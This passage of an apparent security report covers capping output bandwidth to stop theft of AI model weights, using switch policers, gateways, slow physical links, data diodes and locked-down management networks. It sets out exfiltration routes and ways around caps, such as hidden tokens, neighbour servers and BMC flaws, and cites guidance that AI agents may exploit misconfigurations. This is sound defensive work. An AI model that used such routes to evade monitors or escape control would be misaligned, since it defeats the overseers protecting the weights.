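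The simplest remedy is to divide the allowance between the switches. If each of two switches allows 0.5 MB per second, the server can never exceed 1 MB per second in total, and if one switch fails, the server still has about 25 times the bandwidth it needs for plain text. For limits within a switch, the owner has to find out which ports share a bucket. Sending test traffic above the cap and measuring what gets through is more reliable than reading the configuration.

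### What policing does to real users

A policer that drops packets can interrupt answers that didn't cause the excess. For example, if the cap is 1 MB per second with a burst size of 200 KB, a server sending a large image can use up the 200 KB within about a millisecond when the gateway is in the same building and a round trip takes perhaps a tenth of a millisecond. The switch then drops other users' text along with the rest of the image.

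TCP normally adjusts to a limit by keeping less data in transit, but it cannot slow down enough that way here. Even one full-size packet per round trip comes to 15 MB per second, fifteen times the cap, so the sender keeps exceeding the limit and has to wait for a timer before resending. On Linux the wait is usually at least 200 milliseconds, and it doubles each time the resent packet is lost too. A user whose answer arrives at 50 tokens a second would see a pause about as long as ten tokens take to arrive after one loss, and thirty after two in a row. Other users' packets are just as likely to be dropped when the bucket is empty.

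Average traffic figures can hide short bursts that overflow the bucket. The image-generation peaks that Sarbakysh and Moskvin recorded look safe under a cap of 1 MB per second, but a single image sent at full speed could overflow a 200 KB bucket many times over between two readings.

Shaping traffic before it reaches the switch prevents most of these losses. The owner can set the host's own token bucket filter slightly below the switch's cap, with a smaller burst size. Excess packets then wait in the host's queue for a few milliseconds, and the host can send text ahead of images. Software shapers such as Cilium's are accurate enough for this. Both limiters should count headers, or the host's limit may be higher than the switch's.

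An attacker with root on the server can delete the host's shaper, but the policer in the switch still limits the server's output. While the shaper is working, the switch should drop almost nothing, so a sudden rise in its drop counter suggests that somebody has removed the shaper or that a program is bypassing it.

The owner can run a counting-only trial on a switch, as on a DPU, because NX-OS can relabel excess ingress packets and forward them. After the trial, the owner must change the action to drop.

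### What the switch cannot read

A switch chip reads packet headers, and the contents are normally encrypted, so the switch can only measure how much data a server sends, when, and to which address. It cannot distinguish a megabyte of weights from a megabyte of answers, identify which customer the traffic belongs to, or detect whether somebody has hidden part of the weights in a genuine response.

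Features that identify large transfers do not fill this gap. NX-OS has one called Elephant Trap, which Inspur describes as part of a system for managing congestion. It starts tracking a stream as large once the stream has carried about 1 MB, and by default it stops if the stream carries less than 500 bytes in 50 microseconds, a rate of 10 MB per second. A theft that used all of a 1 MB per second cap would be too slow to stay tracked.

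### Neighbours in the same rack

Traffic between two servers in one rack passes through the switch without crossing the uplink. If the cap applies only to packets bound for the gateway, an attacker can copy the weights from one server to its 19 neighbours at full speed and have all 20 servers each send out a twentieth. Sending them out would then take 14 hours instead of 11.6 days, even though the 19 neighbours may never have held the model. A neighbour that runs some other service, such as collecting logs, might have a larger allowance or no cap.

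If the switch meters all traffic arriving at the server's port, a compromised server cannot get around its cap by using its neighbours' spare allowances. A server that holds the weights and can send only 1 MB per second in total needs 11.6 days to send 1 TB, whatever the destination. This does not protect against several compromised servers that each hold the weights, because each can send a different part.

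Servers that share one large model still need an exemption for traffic among themselves if it crosses this switch. The access list should deny traffic between all other neighbouring servers, which rarely need to communicate. It should also deny packets addressed to groups of machines, since Juniper says its policers apply only to packets with a single recipient.

### Capping the ports or the uplink

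An owner could cap only the rack's uplink instead of each port. The table compares the two options for a rack of 20 servers that all hold a 1 TB model, with a cap of 1 MB per second on each port or 5 MB per second on the uplink.

| Caps in place | Time to send 1 TB from one compromised server | From all 20 servers | Limit on copying to neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ports only | 11.6 days | 14 hours | yes |
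| Uplink only | 2.3 days | 2.3 days | no |
| Both | 11.6 days | 2.3 days | yes |

The uplink cap limits an attacker who controls the whole rack, while the port caps limit an attacker who controls one server and show which server it is. Port caps also protect other users, because under an uplink cap alone, one faulty or compromised server could use up the rack's allowance, and the switch would drop the other 19 servers' answers along with the excess.

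Capping the uplink is technically harder. Inspur notes that NX-OS does not support egress policers on certain uplink ports of top-of-rack models, and IP Infusion says its software on Qumran-family chips can limit only ingress traffic. NX-OS can instead share one policer among all the server ports, provided they use the same bucket, and switches like NVIDIA's can put a shaper on the uplink port. If a rack has four uplinks, its allowance must be divided among them, because four caps of 5 MB per second would together allow 20 MB per second.

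Another option is an ingress policer on the next switch, on the port that receives the rack's uplink. Traffic between servers in the same rack doesn't reach that switch, so the top-of-rack switch still needs its port caps. But if the two switches have different administrators and passwords, an attacker who takes over the top-of-rack switch and removes every cap on it can still send only 5 MB per second out of the rack.

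## Limits enforced at upstream gateways and fixed-rate links

A gateway can measure all the traffic leaving the building because every answer passes through it on the way to the internet. Each top-of-rack switch counts only its own rack's traffic.

### Making the gateway the only exit

A gateway can limit only the traffic that passes through it, so the owner first has to close the other routes, usually with default-deny routing. The owner gives the inference servers private network addresses, which routers on the public internet do not route. The top-of-rack switch's access list blocks any traffic it does not explicitly permit, and the owner extends that list to the facility's other routers and firewalls. An attacker with root can rewrite the server's own routing table, but the next router still drops packets that the list does not permit. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026),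 part of the Australian government's security guidelines, calls for gateways to allow only explicitly authorised data flows and to log attempts to send any other data out.

Supporting services can accidentally let data bypass the gateway. When a server looks up an internet name, an internal name server may forward the query to outside name servers, and the query carries a few bytes out. An inference server has no need to look up outside names, so the name server can refuse these queries. Companies also send logs to outside monitoring firms. An inference server's logs should stay inside the network or go through the gateway and count towards the cap.

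Once the gateway is the only exit, an answer leaves as follows.

1. A customer's request arrives at the gateway, which checks the account and gives the request a number.
2. The gateway opens a connection to an inference server and passes on the prompt. The servers cannot open connections outwards.
3. The server streams its answer back, and the gateway subtracts each piece from the allowances for that request, that customer and the whole fleet.
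4. If all three allowances have enough left, the gateway puts the text into new packets and sends them to the customer. Otherwise it delays the answer or ends it.

### Budgets for the fleet, the customer and the request

A switch port can only apply one cap to everything a server sends. The gateway can match each byte to the request it answers, so it can use much tighter limits. If a customer asks for at most 4,000 tokens, the answer should contain at most about 18 KB of text. Chat services often wrap each streamed token in a few hundred bytes of formatting, but if the gateway adds that formatting instead of the server, the owner can limit the server's reply to, say, 40 KB.

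At 40 KB per reply, a thief needs 25 million replies to send a 1 TB model, and somebody has to request and collect each one. If the gateway also limits each customer to 100 MB a day, or more than 20 million tokens, the thief needs 100 accounts working for 100 days, as well as control of the inference servers. The limit is weakest for the largest customers, whose allowances must be far higher and whose passwords and keys an attacker may be able to steal.

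Most gateway software counts requests, because its designers wanted to protect servers from overload. Envoy Gateway's *Rate Limiting*, the manual for a gateway built on the open-source proxy Envoy, gives an example that limits a service to 100 requests a minute. This limit does not cap the volume of data sent. If a compromised server answered each request with 10 MB, it would send out 1 TB in under 17 hours without exceeding the limit.

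Such limits may also be approximate. AWS's *Throttle requests to your HTTP APIs for better throughput in API Gateway* describes the limits on Amazon's managed gateway as best-effort targets that traffic can sometimes exceed. That is reasonable for a website, but an owner who wants a guaranteed bound has to add a byte counter that refuses to send when the tokens run out.

### Encryption

How much a gateway can count depends on where the customer's encryption ends. If it ends at the gateway, the gateway can read the answer, count its tokens, compare the count with the customer's bill, and reject data that isn't valid text. It also builds the outgoing packets itself, so nothing a compromised server put in its packet headers reaches the internet.

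Reading the text also allows a check for weights hidden in ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes doing this by repeating the computation. A model picks each token at random from a list of likely ones, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A second server that runs the same prompt with the same seed nearly always picks the same token, and the exceptions come from small differences in hardware and rounding. If a server swaps tokens to encode the weights, its choices are hard to explain by those differences. The method estimates how likely it is that each token was generated honestly.

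The paper uses those estimates to derive an upper limit on the information an attacker could hide without detection, which is less than 0.5 percent of what the text could carry in theory. For a service that sends 1 TB of text a day, the limit is 5 GB a day, so stealing 1 TB would take 200 days instead of one. The checking server needs only a small random sample of answers.

The gateway is a good place to record the prompts and answers for this check, since an attacker on the inference server cannot edit records kept there. The gateway should also choose the seeds, because a compromised server that chose its own might try many and keep those whose honest output happened to encode the bits the attacker wanted to send. The method detects tampering but does not block it, so someone still has to act on the result. It also covers only the tokens, so timing and packet sizes need other defences.

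If the encryption ends at the inference server, the gateway can still count bytes, packets and connections, and cap output for each request and for the fleet. Like a switch, it cannot read the contents, so it cannot remove formatting or record text for checking. Some companies have a good reason to end encryption at the server. In a report with the security firm Pattern Labs, Anthropic describes confidential inference, in which only servers verified as trustworthy can read the data. An ordinary gateway would then handle only ciphertext. An owner could use attestation to verify the gateway too, but customers would then also have to trust its code with their conversations.

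### The gateway as a target

Anyone who can send a request can send data to the gateway, whereas a top-of-rack switch has no such contact with the public. The gateway's software has to decrypt connections, interpret web requests, check accounts and choose a server for each prompt, and flaws in programs that do these jobs regularly appear in public advisories.

A break-in also does more damage at the gateway than at a switch, because the attacker can lift the cap on the whole fleet instead of one rack. The gateway doesn't hold the weights, so the attacker would still need to compromise a server to get them, but the gateway connects to every server and is a good place to attack from. The Australian Signals Directorate treats a gateway as being as sensitive as the most sensitive network it connects, which here means protecting it as carefully as the servers that hold the weights. Its administrators'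 credentials need the same protection.

The owner can reduce the risk by splitting the gateway in two. An outer machine deals with customers and runs the complicated software. An inner machine sits between it and the inference servers and does little except count bytes. If an attacker from the internet takes over the outer machine, the cap still holds. Reading text would require more code on the inner machine, so an owner may prefer to leave that job to the outer one.

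In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt proposed inner and outer data centres arranged this way. They could also save bandwidth by using their own protocol between them. In his example, one message carries ten tokens for each of 128 requests. At his optimistic figure of 0.1 bits per token, the content is about 128 bits, while the headers of an ordinary internet packet take at least 320 bits. He suggests replacing the headers with a batch number of 8 or 16 bits.

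A second machine does not prevent copying inside the facility, because that traffic never reaches the gateway. An attacker could move the weights to another machine and then spend weeks looking for a different exit, such as an engineer's workstation, a backup service or a forgotten internet-connected test system. The owner therefore still needs the switch's port caps and access lists.

### Several gateways, several allowances

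One gateway is also a single point of failure, so companies run several copies, which can multiply the cap. According to Envoy Gateway, a local limit applies separately to each copy, while a global limit covers all copies together. Ten copies with a local limit of 50 MB per second would let through 500 MB per second, enough to send 1 TB in 33 minutes.

Many companies also start new copies automatically when traffic rises. If each copy enforces its own limit, the extra traffic from a theft could raise the total cap by triggering new copies, each with a fresh allowance. Dividing the fleet's budget by the maximum number of copies the system may start avoids this.

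A global limit needs a shared count that every copy of the gateway consults. Envoy's *Global rate limiting* recommends two stages. A token bucket in each copy absorbs large bursts so they don't overwhelm the shared service, which then applies the finer limit. For an output cap, the token buckets also loosely limit each copy if the shared count is wrong.

AWS applies its gateway limits per account in each Region, its term for a group of data centres in one part of the world. A company that serves customers from three Regions therefore has three allowances, and an attacker who controls servers in all three could send out a third of the weights from each. To limit the total, the company would have to divide one worldwide budget among the Regions.

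Alternatively, all the copies in a facility can share one capped cable to the outside. The number of gateways then does not affect the total, provided that any backup cable is capped too.

### Links that can go no faster

Every limiter described so far compares traffic with a number that an administrator can change, whereas a slow link limits traffic through its hardware. If the only cable out of a facility connects to equipment that can send at most 10 megabits per second, nobody can send data through it faster than that without replacing the equipment, even if they change the software.

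A 1 Gb/s link carries 125 MB per second, so sending 1 TB takes 10¹² / (1.25 × 10⁸) = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. A 10 Mb/s link carries 1.25 MB per second and takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days. The last column of the table uses the same busy server as before, at 4.5 bytes per token.

| Link speed | Bytes per second | Time to send 1 TB | Busy servers whose plain text it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
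| 1 Gb/s | 125 MB | 2.2 hours | about 5,500 |
| 100 Mb/s | 12.5 MB | 22 hours | about 550 |
| 10 Mb/s | 1.25 MB | 9.3 days | about 55 |
| 115.2 kb/s (an old serial port) | 11.5 KB | 2.75 years | half of one |

Packet headers and the gaps between packets take up about 5 percent of an Ethernet link's capacity, so stealing the model over the 10 Mb/s link would take closer to 9.8 days. But if a thief could compress the model to 144 GB, as the experiments on small models suggest might be possible, the transfer would take 32 hours over the same link.

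Ethernet's common low speeds are also a coarse control because they are a factor of ten apart. The example facility of 1,000 servers needs more than 20 MB per second to send its text. A 100 Mb/s link is too slow for that, and an attacker could copy the model out over a 1 Gb/s link in an afternoon. The owner could use two or three 100 Mb/s links, give each group of about 50 servers its own 10 Mb/s link, or compress the text to fit a slower link. An attacker who controls every group could combine the capacity of separate links, as with separate caps.

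A fast port configured to run slowly gives much weaker protection than a link whose hardware can't run faster, although the two look the same on a traffic graph. Most modern Ethernet ports can run at several speeds, and the two ends of a cable normally agree on the fastest one they share. An administrator can set a gigabit port to 10 Mb/s with a single command, and an attacker with that administrator's password can set it back. The limit is physical only if at least one device on the path has no faster mode, as with some Ethernet chips made for factory sensors, which run only at 10 Mb/s.

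The cable itself is seldom a reliable limit. Optical fibre can carry far more than any of these speeds, and the equipment at each end determines the actual speed. Copper is a little better because ordinary gigabit Ethernet needs four pairs of wires, so a cable with two pairs cannot carry it, but two pairs are still enough for 100 Mb/s. An owner who wants to rely on a slow link should check the data sheets of the chips at both ends and whether a firmware update could unlock a higher speed.

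An attacker can defeat a physically slow link only by getting someone into the building to replace a device or plug in another cable. This protects the cap much better than a password does, but it makes the cap depend on physical security. Greenblatt's sketch in the Redwood Research post includes extensive physical security, with a single entrance to the data centre for all people and cables and a metal cage in the walls to block radio signals. He wants the upload cables to be physically capable of only a limited rate, in case every monitor fails.

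He also wants several monitors that share no components. An optical splitter, a passive piece of glass, sends each one a copy of the light in the cable. Some could use chips from an unusual manufacturing process, in case somebody has planted a flaw in the standard ones. These could also show the total on an attached screen instead of connecting to any network. Very simple equipment can keep up with a 10 Mb/s link.

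*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) uses the same kind of tap to let an outside auditor check what a company computes. A device on each wire out of the cluster records a cryptographic fingerprint of everything that passes. The auditor can later ask for the original data, check it against the fingerprint, and send it to a separate facility for inspection. The design adds a "Secure Gateway Device" to remove signals that these checks would miss, including those hidden in timing, packet headers and the analogue properties of the transmission. Amodo Design's tests showed that fingerprinting traffic at hundreds of gigabits per second is hard, but a capped output link would carry only a tiny fraction of that.

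A theft that lasts nine days also gives the owner time to change what the thief is copying. Greenblatt points out that consistently shuffling the order of a model's neurons takes very little time and doesn't change its answers. If the owner does this regularly, pieces copied on different days no longer fit together. The thief would have to work out a standard order after each shuffle without attracting attention, or send much more data.

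### The SL5 Standard's bandwidth control

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes further than earlier public guidance by making a physical limit the main defence against theft. It is a preliminary draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to resist the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. It is written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls.

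The standard confines all work on the most sensitive models to a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, Weight Enclaves hold the systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those for training and inference. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only software that the company has tested and signed.

NIST control SC-7(10), which covers the boundary of the enclave, calls for an organisation to prevent data from leaking out and to test whether leaks are possible. Thiergart and colleagues add that the organisation should do this with "physical bandwidth limitation" on traffic leaving the enclave. The limit should be low enough, given the size of the model and the expected attackers, that stealing the weights would take the attackers unacceptably long. The organisation should also monitor traffic and look for hidden messages, but the physical limit must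 hold even if those measures fail.

The control depends on the protected models being much larger than the output the company needs to send across the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and say that other controls are necessary where it fails. For the theft of a 1 TB model to take two years, the whole enclave could send at most 16 KB per second, or about 3,500 tokens of plain text. That is enough for 70 AI agents writing 50 tokens per second each. A company that wants thousands of agents doing its research would have to accept a faster theft or send much less text.

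The standard suggests several ways to send less:

- put systems that need a lot of the model's output inside the enclave;
- remove the model's reasoning and send only its answer;
- combine results, or extract only the necessary part;
- have the strong model write a high-level plan for an experiment, and let weaker models outside the enclave carry it out.

If nine-tenths of an agent's tokens are reasoning, removing them raises the number of agents in the example from 70 to 700. The cap works even if the software that removes them is compromised, because sending everything would only fill the slow link. The last suggestion probably saves the most, but the company then has to protect the plans, which may be worth stealing too.

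Anything too big for the link has to travel on encrypted physical media. A single drive can hold a 1 TB model, so this rule moves part of the risk from the network to the people who handle the drives. The standard calls for two people to authorise critical operations on protected models. The rule would also make it hard to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues give a speculative example of training in which the sites exchange updates once a day on drives carried between them.

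The control in the draft is meant mainly for a company whose models do AI research internally, on a network with no public services. The cap limits what the enclave sends to the company's own staff and weaker models, and a thief would still have to get the weights off a network with no outside connection. A company that serves customers directly from the weights has a harder problem, because it sends out more output and its network is connected to the outside, so this control is not a model for capping a public chatbot.

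The draft also lists the bandwidth thresholds, its most important numbers, among its unresolved questions, along with whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. The control does not define what counts as a physical limit. Its term "hardware-enforced rate limiting" could describe a chip with no faster mode or a switch that applies a configurable rate in hardware. An attacker with the switch's password could change the configurable rate.

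### Data diodes

A 10 Mb/s link is far too slow to load a 1 TB model into the enclave. The owner needs a fast inbound path that an attacker cannot use to send anything out, and a data diode provides one.

A simple diode is an optical cable with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. The receiving side has nothing that could send light back, so no software can reverse the flow. But the receiver cannot confirm what arrived. Isode, which sells secure messaging software, notes that such diodes commonly use UDP, which sends packets without confirmation, and that nothing guarantees delivery. To load a model, the sender can add spare data from which the receiver rebuilds lost packets, and the receiver can check the finished copy against a fingerprint. The diode also eliminates the confirmations that ordinary TCP would send back, which came to nearly 14 GB for a 1 TB model in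 the earlier example.

A diode controls the direction of traffic but doesn't limit its volume. One that points into the enclave completely prevents theft through that cable. One that points outwards stops an attacker from sending commands in through the cable, but at 10 Gb/s it would let a 1 TB model out in about 13 minutes. GCSB's *Diodes* (2025), a chapter of the security manual from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, says that agencies "must" use diodes on one-way connections between networks of different classifications, and that they "should" monitor how much data passes through. It adds that a sudden change in volume may be a sign of an attack.

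An inference service must receive prompts and send answers, so the owner can use one data diode for each direction. The two directions then no longer share equipment, and the inward path can run at 100 Gb/s while the outward path uses a transmitter that cannot exceed 10 Mb/s. This doesn't isolate the servers, because an attacker who can send data in through one diode and receive it through the other has a complete connection.

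### RAND's design for inference data centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes facilities that would run already trained models and protect them at SL5. The design combines diodes with a building planned around them.

- Partitions divide the system into separate realms, so that a break-in to one does not give access to the rest.
- Data diodes make the connections between parts of the system one-way.
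- Formally verified protocols govern what crosses from one realm to another. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design does what its specification requires, instead of testing it on examples.

In RAND's "concept-to-circuit" method, engineers carry a small set of purpose-built features from the first idea down to the hardware and leave out everything else, whereas gateways usually gain features over time. Keeping the feature set small makes formal proof practical, because the difficulty of proving anything about a program grows quickly with its size.

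A proof guarantees only what the specification states, so a protocol proven to pass nothing except correctly formatted answers would still pass weights that an attacker had disguised as answers. To enforce an output cap, the specification would also have to include a maximum size and rate, or a slow link would have to impose those limits.

The facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND says these constraints limit how widely the design could be used. It recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software would be especially hard for a commercial service to accept, because companies often change their serving programs to make them faster and support new models.

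RAND also says that the facilities can be built today with proven technologies, and in the same summary urges the organisations involved to begin detailed design and prototyping. These statements are compatible, since diodes and verified protocols already exist separately. But nobody has prototyped such a facility, so there is no evidence yet of how many customers one could serve, or how often its operators would need to make exceptions to the rules.

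## Keeping control of the limiter away from the server

A token bucket in a network card, switch or gateway enforces whatever limit its administrators set, so its protection depends on who can act as an administrator. The test for each enforcer is whether an attacker with root on the server could obtain anything that lets them change its rule, firmware or counters. The rule includes the access lists that decide which traffic the cap covers. New firmware can replace the code that applies the rule, and resetting the counters can hide a theft from the people who might stop it.

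"Obtainable" covers much more than the server itself. Root may yield a password for another machine, and that machine may hold a key to the enforcer. An owner can trace these connections with a list:

1. Write down the server.
2. Add every device, account, password and key that something on the list can read, reset or control.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.
4. If the list now contains the enforcer, or an account that can configure it, the cap does not hold against an attacker with root on the server.

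Suppose that root can reset the password of the server's BMC, that all BMCs share a network with the switches' administration ports, and that engineers use one password for both BMCs and switches. An attacker with root on the server can then take over its BMC, obtain the shared password, and use it to configure a switch, although nobody intended the server to have that access.

The list records only the control that devices grant by design, but an undiscovered flaw can grant more. The owner should therefore also mark every listed device that can send packets to the enforcer's administration interface, even if the device has no password for it. Cutting those connections protects against such flaws.

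### The host's interface to its BMC

BMCs run independently of the host's operating system, as Guo and Tomlinson write, but the host can often control them. In *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Moore (2026) explained that root on the host can usually administer the BMC without a BMC password. Many BMCs treat any request that arrives through the server's internal maintenance channel as coming from an administrator, so the host can add a BMC account or set a new password. HPE ships a similar feature that logs the host in automatically. Many servers also have a network link between host and BMC inside the case, where no switch can filter it.

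An attacker who controls the BMC can send the weights out through its network port, which a cap on the main link does not cover. The BMC is also on the management network, so the attacker can use it to try to reach other BMCs and the enforcers.

To close this route, the owner disables management from the host. According to Moore, companies that rent out bare-metal servers already do this because their customers have root. OpenBMC, a widely used open-source BMC system, has a filter that restricts what the host may ask for, but the owner has to turn it on, and it covers only the standard internal channel. The owner has to disable the manufacturer's channels and the internal network link separately. Two older generations of a common BMC chip also contain hardware bridges that let the host read and write the BMC's memory. The bridges are enabled by default, and firmware has to switch them off.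 Researchers published this flaw in January 2019, and manufacturers went on shipping affected parts for years.

After that, engineers can no longer read a server's sensors or update its BMC from the host's operating system, and must use the management network instead. On that network, each BMC should be able to exchange traffic only with the machines that manage it, and not with other BMCs, the internet or the switches' administration ports.

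Many companies put BMCs and switch administration on one "out-of-band" network, separate from ordinary traffic, but an attacker who gets in through a server's BMC is then on the same network as the switches' administration ports. The devices that enforce the caps therefore need their own management network. An advantage of putting the caps in the top-of-rack switches is that this network can be small, connecting only those switches and the gateways. If the caps are in DPUs, it must also reach a card in every server.

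The owner should also cap each BMC's port. Sensor readings and logs take little bandwidth, and sending 1 TB at 10 KB per second would take about three years. A thousand BMCs at that rate could still send 1 TB in 28 hours, so the owner should also limit the network's combined output or give it no route out of the facility.

On some servers, the BMC has no separate cable and shares the host's network card and switch port. The cap on that port then covers the BMC's traffic, but the BMC is reachable from the ordinary network. Moore notes that an ordinary management command can switch a BMC between a dedicated port and a shared one. Dell, Lenovo and Cisco restrict the command to BMC administrators, but Huawei also allows it for operators, who have fewer rights. So an owner who plugs in a separate cable still has to check that the setting hasn't changed.

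### The DPU's links inside the server

Zero Trust mode stops the host from administering a BlueField card over the server's main bus, but the host may still be able to reach the card indirectly through the baseboard management controller (BMC).

One indirect route is the platform management bus, a slow internal link over which the BMC queries network cards, power supplies and GPUs for information about themselves. Moore points out that nothing on this bus checks the identity of the devices attached to it, so an attacker who controls the BMC can send the card messages that look legitimate. The possible damage depends on which settings the card accepts over the bus. The owner should ask the manufacturer and, where possible, limit the bus to reading temperatures and similar data.

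Lee and colleagues connect IOValve's DPU to the server's BMC with a cable so that the DPU can control the BMC. The cable carries traffic in both directions, and root on the host may control the BMC, so the DPU should open connections to the BMC and refuse any that the BMC tries to open to it.

The BlueField card's own management controller can remove the lock, so it needs protecting too. Moore charts how far attackers could get with seven products, including BlueField-3, from a connection without a login through to control of the host. Some steps in the chart are only partial or not established, so it doesn't prove that somebody can unlock the card this way. It is still a good reason to connect the card's controller to the enforcers' network instead of the one the BMCs use, with passwords that no BMC shares.

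### Switch administration over the ordinary network

Most data-centre switches have a separate port for administration, but their software may also accept logins on the addresses that servers use for ordinary traffic (in-band management). If this is on, an attacker with root on the server can connect to the switch's login service and needs only a password or a flaw in that service to get in.

The owner can configure the switch to accept logins only on its administration port and to drop packets that servers send to the switch itself. A few protocols may need exceptions. In some networks, for example, servers exchange routing information with the switch, so the switch has to interpret messages that an attacker can write. An inference server sends its answers to one gateway, so it can use a fixed route instead.

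Many companies store administrators' accounts on a central login server, and the switch relies on that server to check logins. An attacker who controls the login server can approve their own login, even if the switch's administration port is on an isolated network. The enforcers' login server should therefore be on the enforcers' network, and the inference servers should use a different login server.

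### Passwords and keys left on the host

Administrators leave credentials on servers during routine work. A monitoring program may read the switch's counters with an account that can also change its settings, or a deployment script may contain a key for the DPU's operating system. An engineer may log in to a switch from the server while investigating a fault, which leaves the session in the server's memory.

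The intruder could also be an AI agent. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published practices for handling AI agents that act outside their instructions during training and evaluation. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". An agent with root access can read every file on a server in minutes, so a key stored there is not safe even if a human intruder might overlook it.

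A BMC has to store its passwords in a form it can recover, because its older login protocol, IPMI, uses the password itself to answer each login attempt. Moore found that one manufacturer encrypts the stored passwords with the same key in every unit. An attacker who takes over one of these BMCs can read its passwords, and can then log in to all the company's other BMCs if they share a password. Moore also found 694 HPE servers, at 84 organisations, whose BMCs still used the password printed on the factory label.

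IPMI also has a design flaw, public since 2013, that lets anyone obtain from a BMC a value derived from an account's password. An attacker can then test password guesses against that value offline. In Moore's sample of about 130,000 devices on corporate networks, 47 percent disclosed such a value. Giving each BMC its own long random password makes guessing impractical, and turning IPMI off removes the problem.

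The owner needs separate accounts for enforcers and servers, so that a login for one does not work on the other. Each administrator should log in with a hardware key, a small device that answers a login challenge without revealing its secret, so that an intruder can't log in with a copied key file. An intruder could still take over a session that an administrator opened from a compromised server, so administrators should configure enforcers only from workstations that they use for nothing else. Monitoring programs should have accounts that can read counters but not change or reset them.

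### Orchestrators that write to both sides

An orchestrator is software that configures many machines from one place. A company that uses the same orchestrator for its servers and its switches can move a server to another rack with one command. But each server usually runs an agent, a program that takes instructions from the orchestrator and holds a credential for contacting it. If that credential grants too many rights, or the orchestrator has a flaw, an attacker with root on one server can take over the orchestrator and use it to lift the cap.

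The AI data centre layout that Guo and Tomlinson describe makes it easy to overlook the need to manage servers and switches separately. Its "Management Zone" configures the compute servers, sets up the network, manages user identities and runs the job schedulers, and the BMCs' network also connects to it. They recommend strict checks on every user and device, which would help, but their draft does not separate the systems that manage servers from those that manage switches.

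A company can run a second, much smaller orchestrator for enforcers, with its own code repository, login server and administrators. It needs no agent on the inference servers, and they should not be able to connect to it. The two orchestrators have to agree on some facts, such as which server is plugged into which port. The second orchestrator can fetch that information as a file and check it. The file may name a server's role, such as "text inference", but the second orchestrator decides which cap belongs to each role. An attacker who alters the file could still get a server the loosest approved cap, but nothing looser, so the owner should compare any change of role with a physical record of the cabling.

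The owner can check these separations from a test server, logged in as root.

| Route | What to try from the test server | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | Read or change its accounts through each internal channel | It refuses or does not answer |
| DPU | Request a change of mode or new firmware | It refuses and reports the request |
| Switch | Connect to every address the switch uses | No login service answers |
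| Stored credentials | Search disk and memory, and try what turns up on the enforcers | No enforcer accepts any of them |
| Orchestrator | Use the server's own credential to request a new cap | It denies the request and raises an alarm |

### Approving a higher cap

Legitimate cap changes need their own process, for example when a new image feature requires more bandwidth or a company moves a larger model onto a group of servers. Lowering a cap can only interrupt the service, so one person or an automatic alarm should be able to do it. Raising a cap exposes the weights, so it should require two people, as the SL5 Standard also requires for critical operations on protected models.

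1. An engineer writes a file with the new value, the ports it applies to and the time at which it expires.
2. Somebody from a different team reviews the file, and both sign it with their hardware keys.
3. The enforcers' orchestrator checks both signatures, confirms that the file's version number is higher than the last one, and installs the rule.
4. A separate program reads the rule back from the device and compares it with the signed file.
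5. When the change expires, the orchestrator restores the previous value.

The version number stops an attacker from submitting an old file that permitted a higher rate. The signature must also be cryptographic. Moore describes a BMC that accepts a saved configuration with no signature, only a checksum, which its firmware calculates and then ignores. Even if the firmware used the checksum, it would detect only accidental damage, since anyone who alters the file can calculate a new one. Another manufacturer's BMC reads the key for checking its firmware from a file that users can replace. The key that verifies a cap should be stored where the configuration process cannot write.

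Many switches check signatures on their firmware but accept any setting from a logged-in administrator. On those switches, the two signatures protect the cap only if no account except the orchestrator's can change it. A network engineer who can still log in and type a new rate can bypass the second person's approval. The owner should remove the engineers' everyday rights to change the enforcers and keep one emergency account, with its hardware key in a safe and an alarm on every login.

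The program that reads the rule back should run on a machine that cannot change any enforcer, under the control of people who do not administer the switches. It needs to check everything that affects the cap: the rate, the burst size, the ports, the access lists, the firmware version and, on a DPU, the lock. An attacker who knows when the program takes its readings could lift the cap, send 1 TB of weights in 20 seconds at 400 Gb/s, and restore the old value between two readings a minute apart. The program should also check the total number of bytes sent, which would have jumped by 1 TB.

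By then, though, the weights are gone. Reading back helps when a second cap, run by different administrators, sits further along the route. If the next switch still limits the rack to 5 MB per second, a thief can send only 300 MB, or 0.03 percent of the model, in the minute before the read-back triggers an alarm.

A compromised enforcer may also report the approved rule while applying another. The owner can detect this by comparing the enforcer's byte counts with those of the next device, and by sending test traffic above the cap to see how much gets through. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the US agencies' October 2026 practices similarly advise operators to confirm that monitors, logs, lists of permitted destinations and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident.

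### BMC flaws that attackers have used

CVE-2024-54085 lets an attacker get past the login of MegaRAC, BMC software from AMI that several server manufacturers use. Its severity score is 10 out of 10. On 25 June 2025 it became the first BMC flaw that CISA added to its catalogue of flaws attackers are known to have exploited.

An attacker who used this flaw against an inference server could restart the machine and load another operating system to gain root. A cap enforced by the host's own software would then fail. A cap on a DPU in its default mode would also fail, because the DPU trusts the host's administrator. A locked DPU would still enforce its cap unless it accepted commands from the BMC, and a switch would still enforce its cap unless its administration port was reachable from the BMC's network.

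The flaw could still defeat switch caps without changing any of them. Servers in a fleet tend to have the same BMC firmware, so if BMCs can reach one another on the management network, an attacker could go from one to the next until they held the whole fleet. They could then combine the servers' allowances without exceeding the limit on any switch port. A per-server cap assumes that the attacker has only a few servers, and isolating the BMCs protects that assumption.

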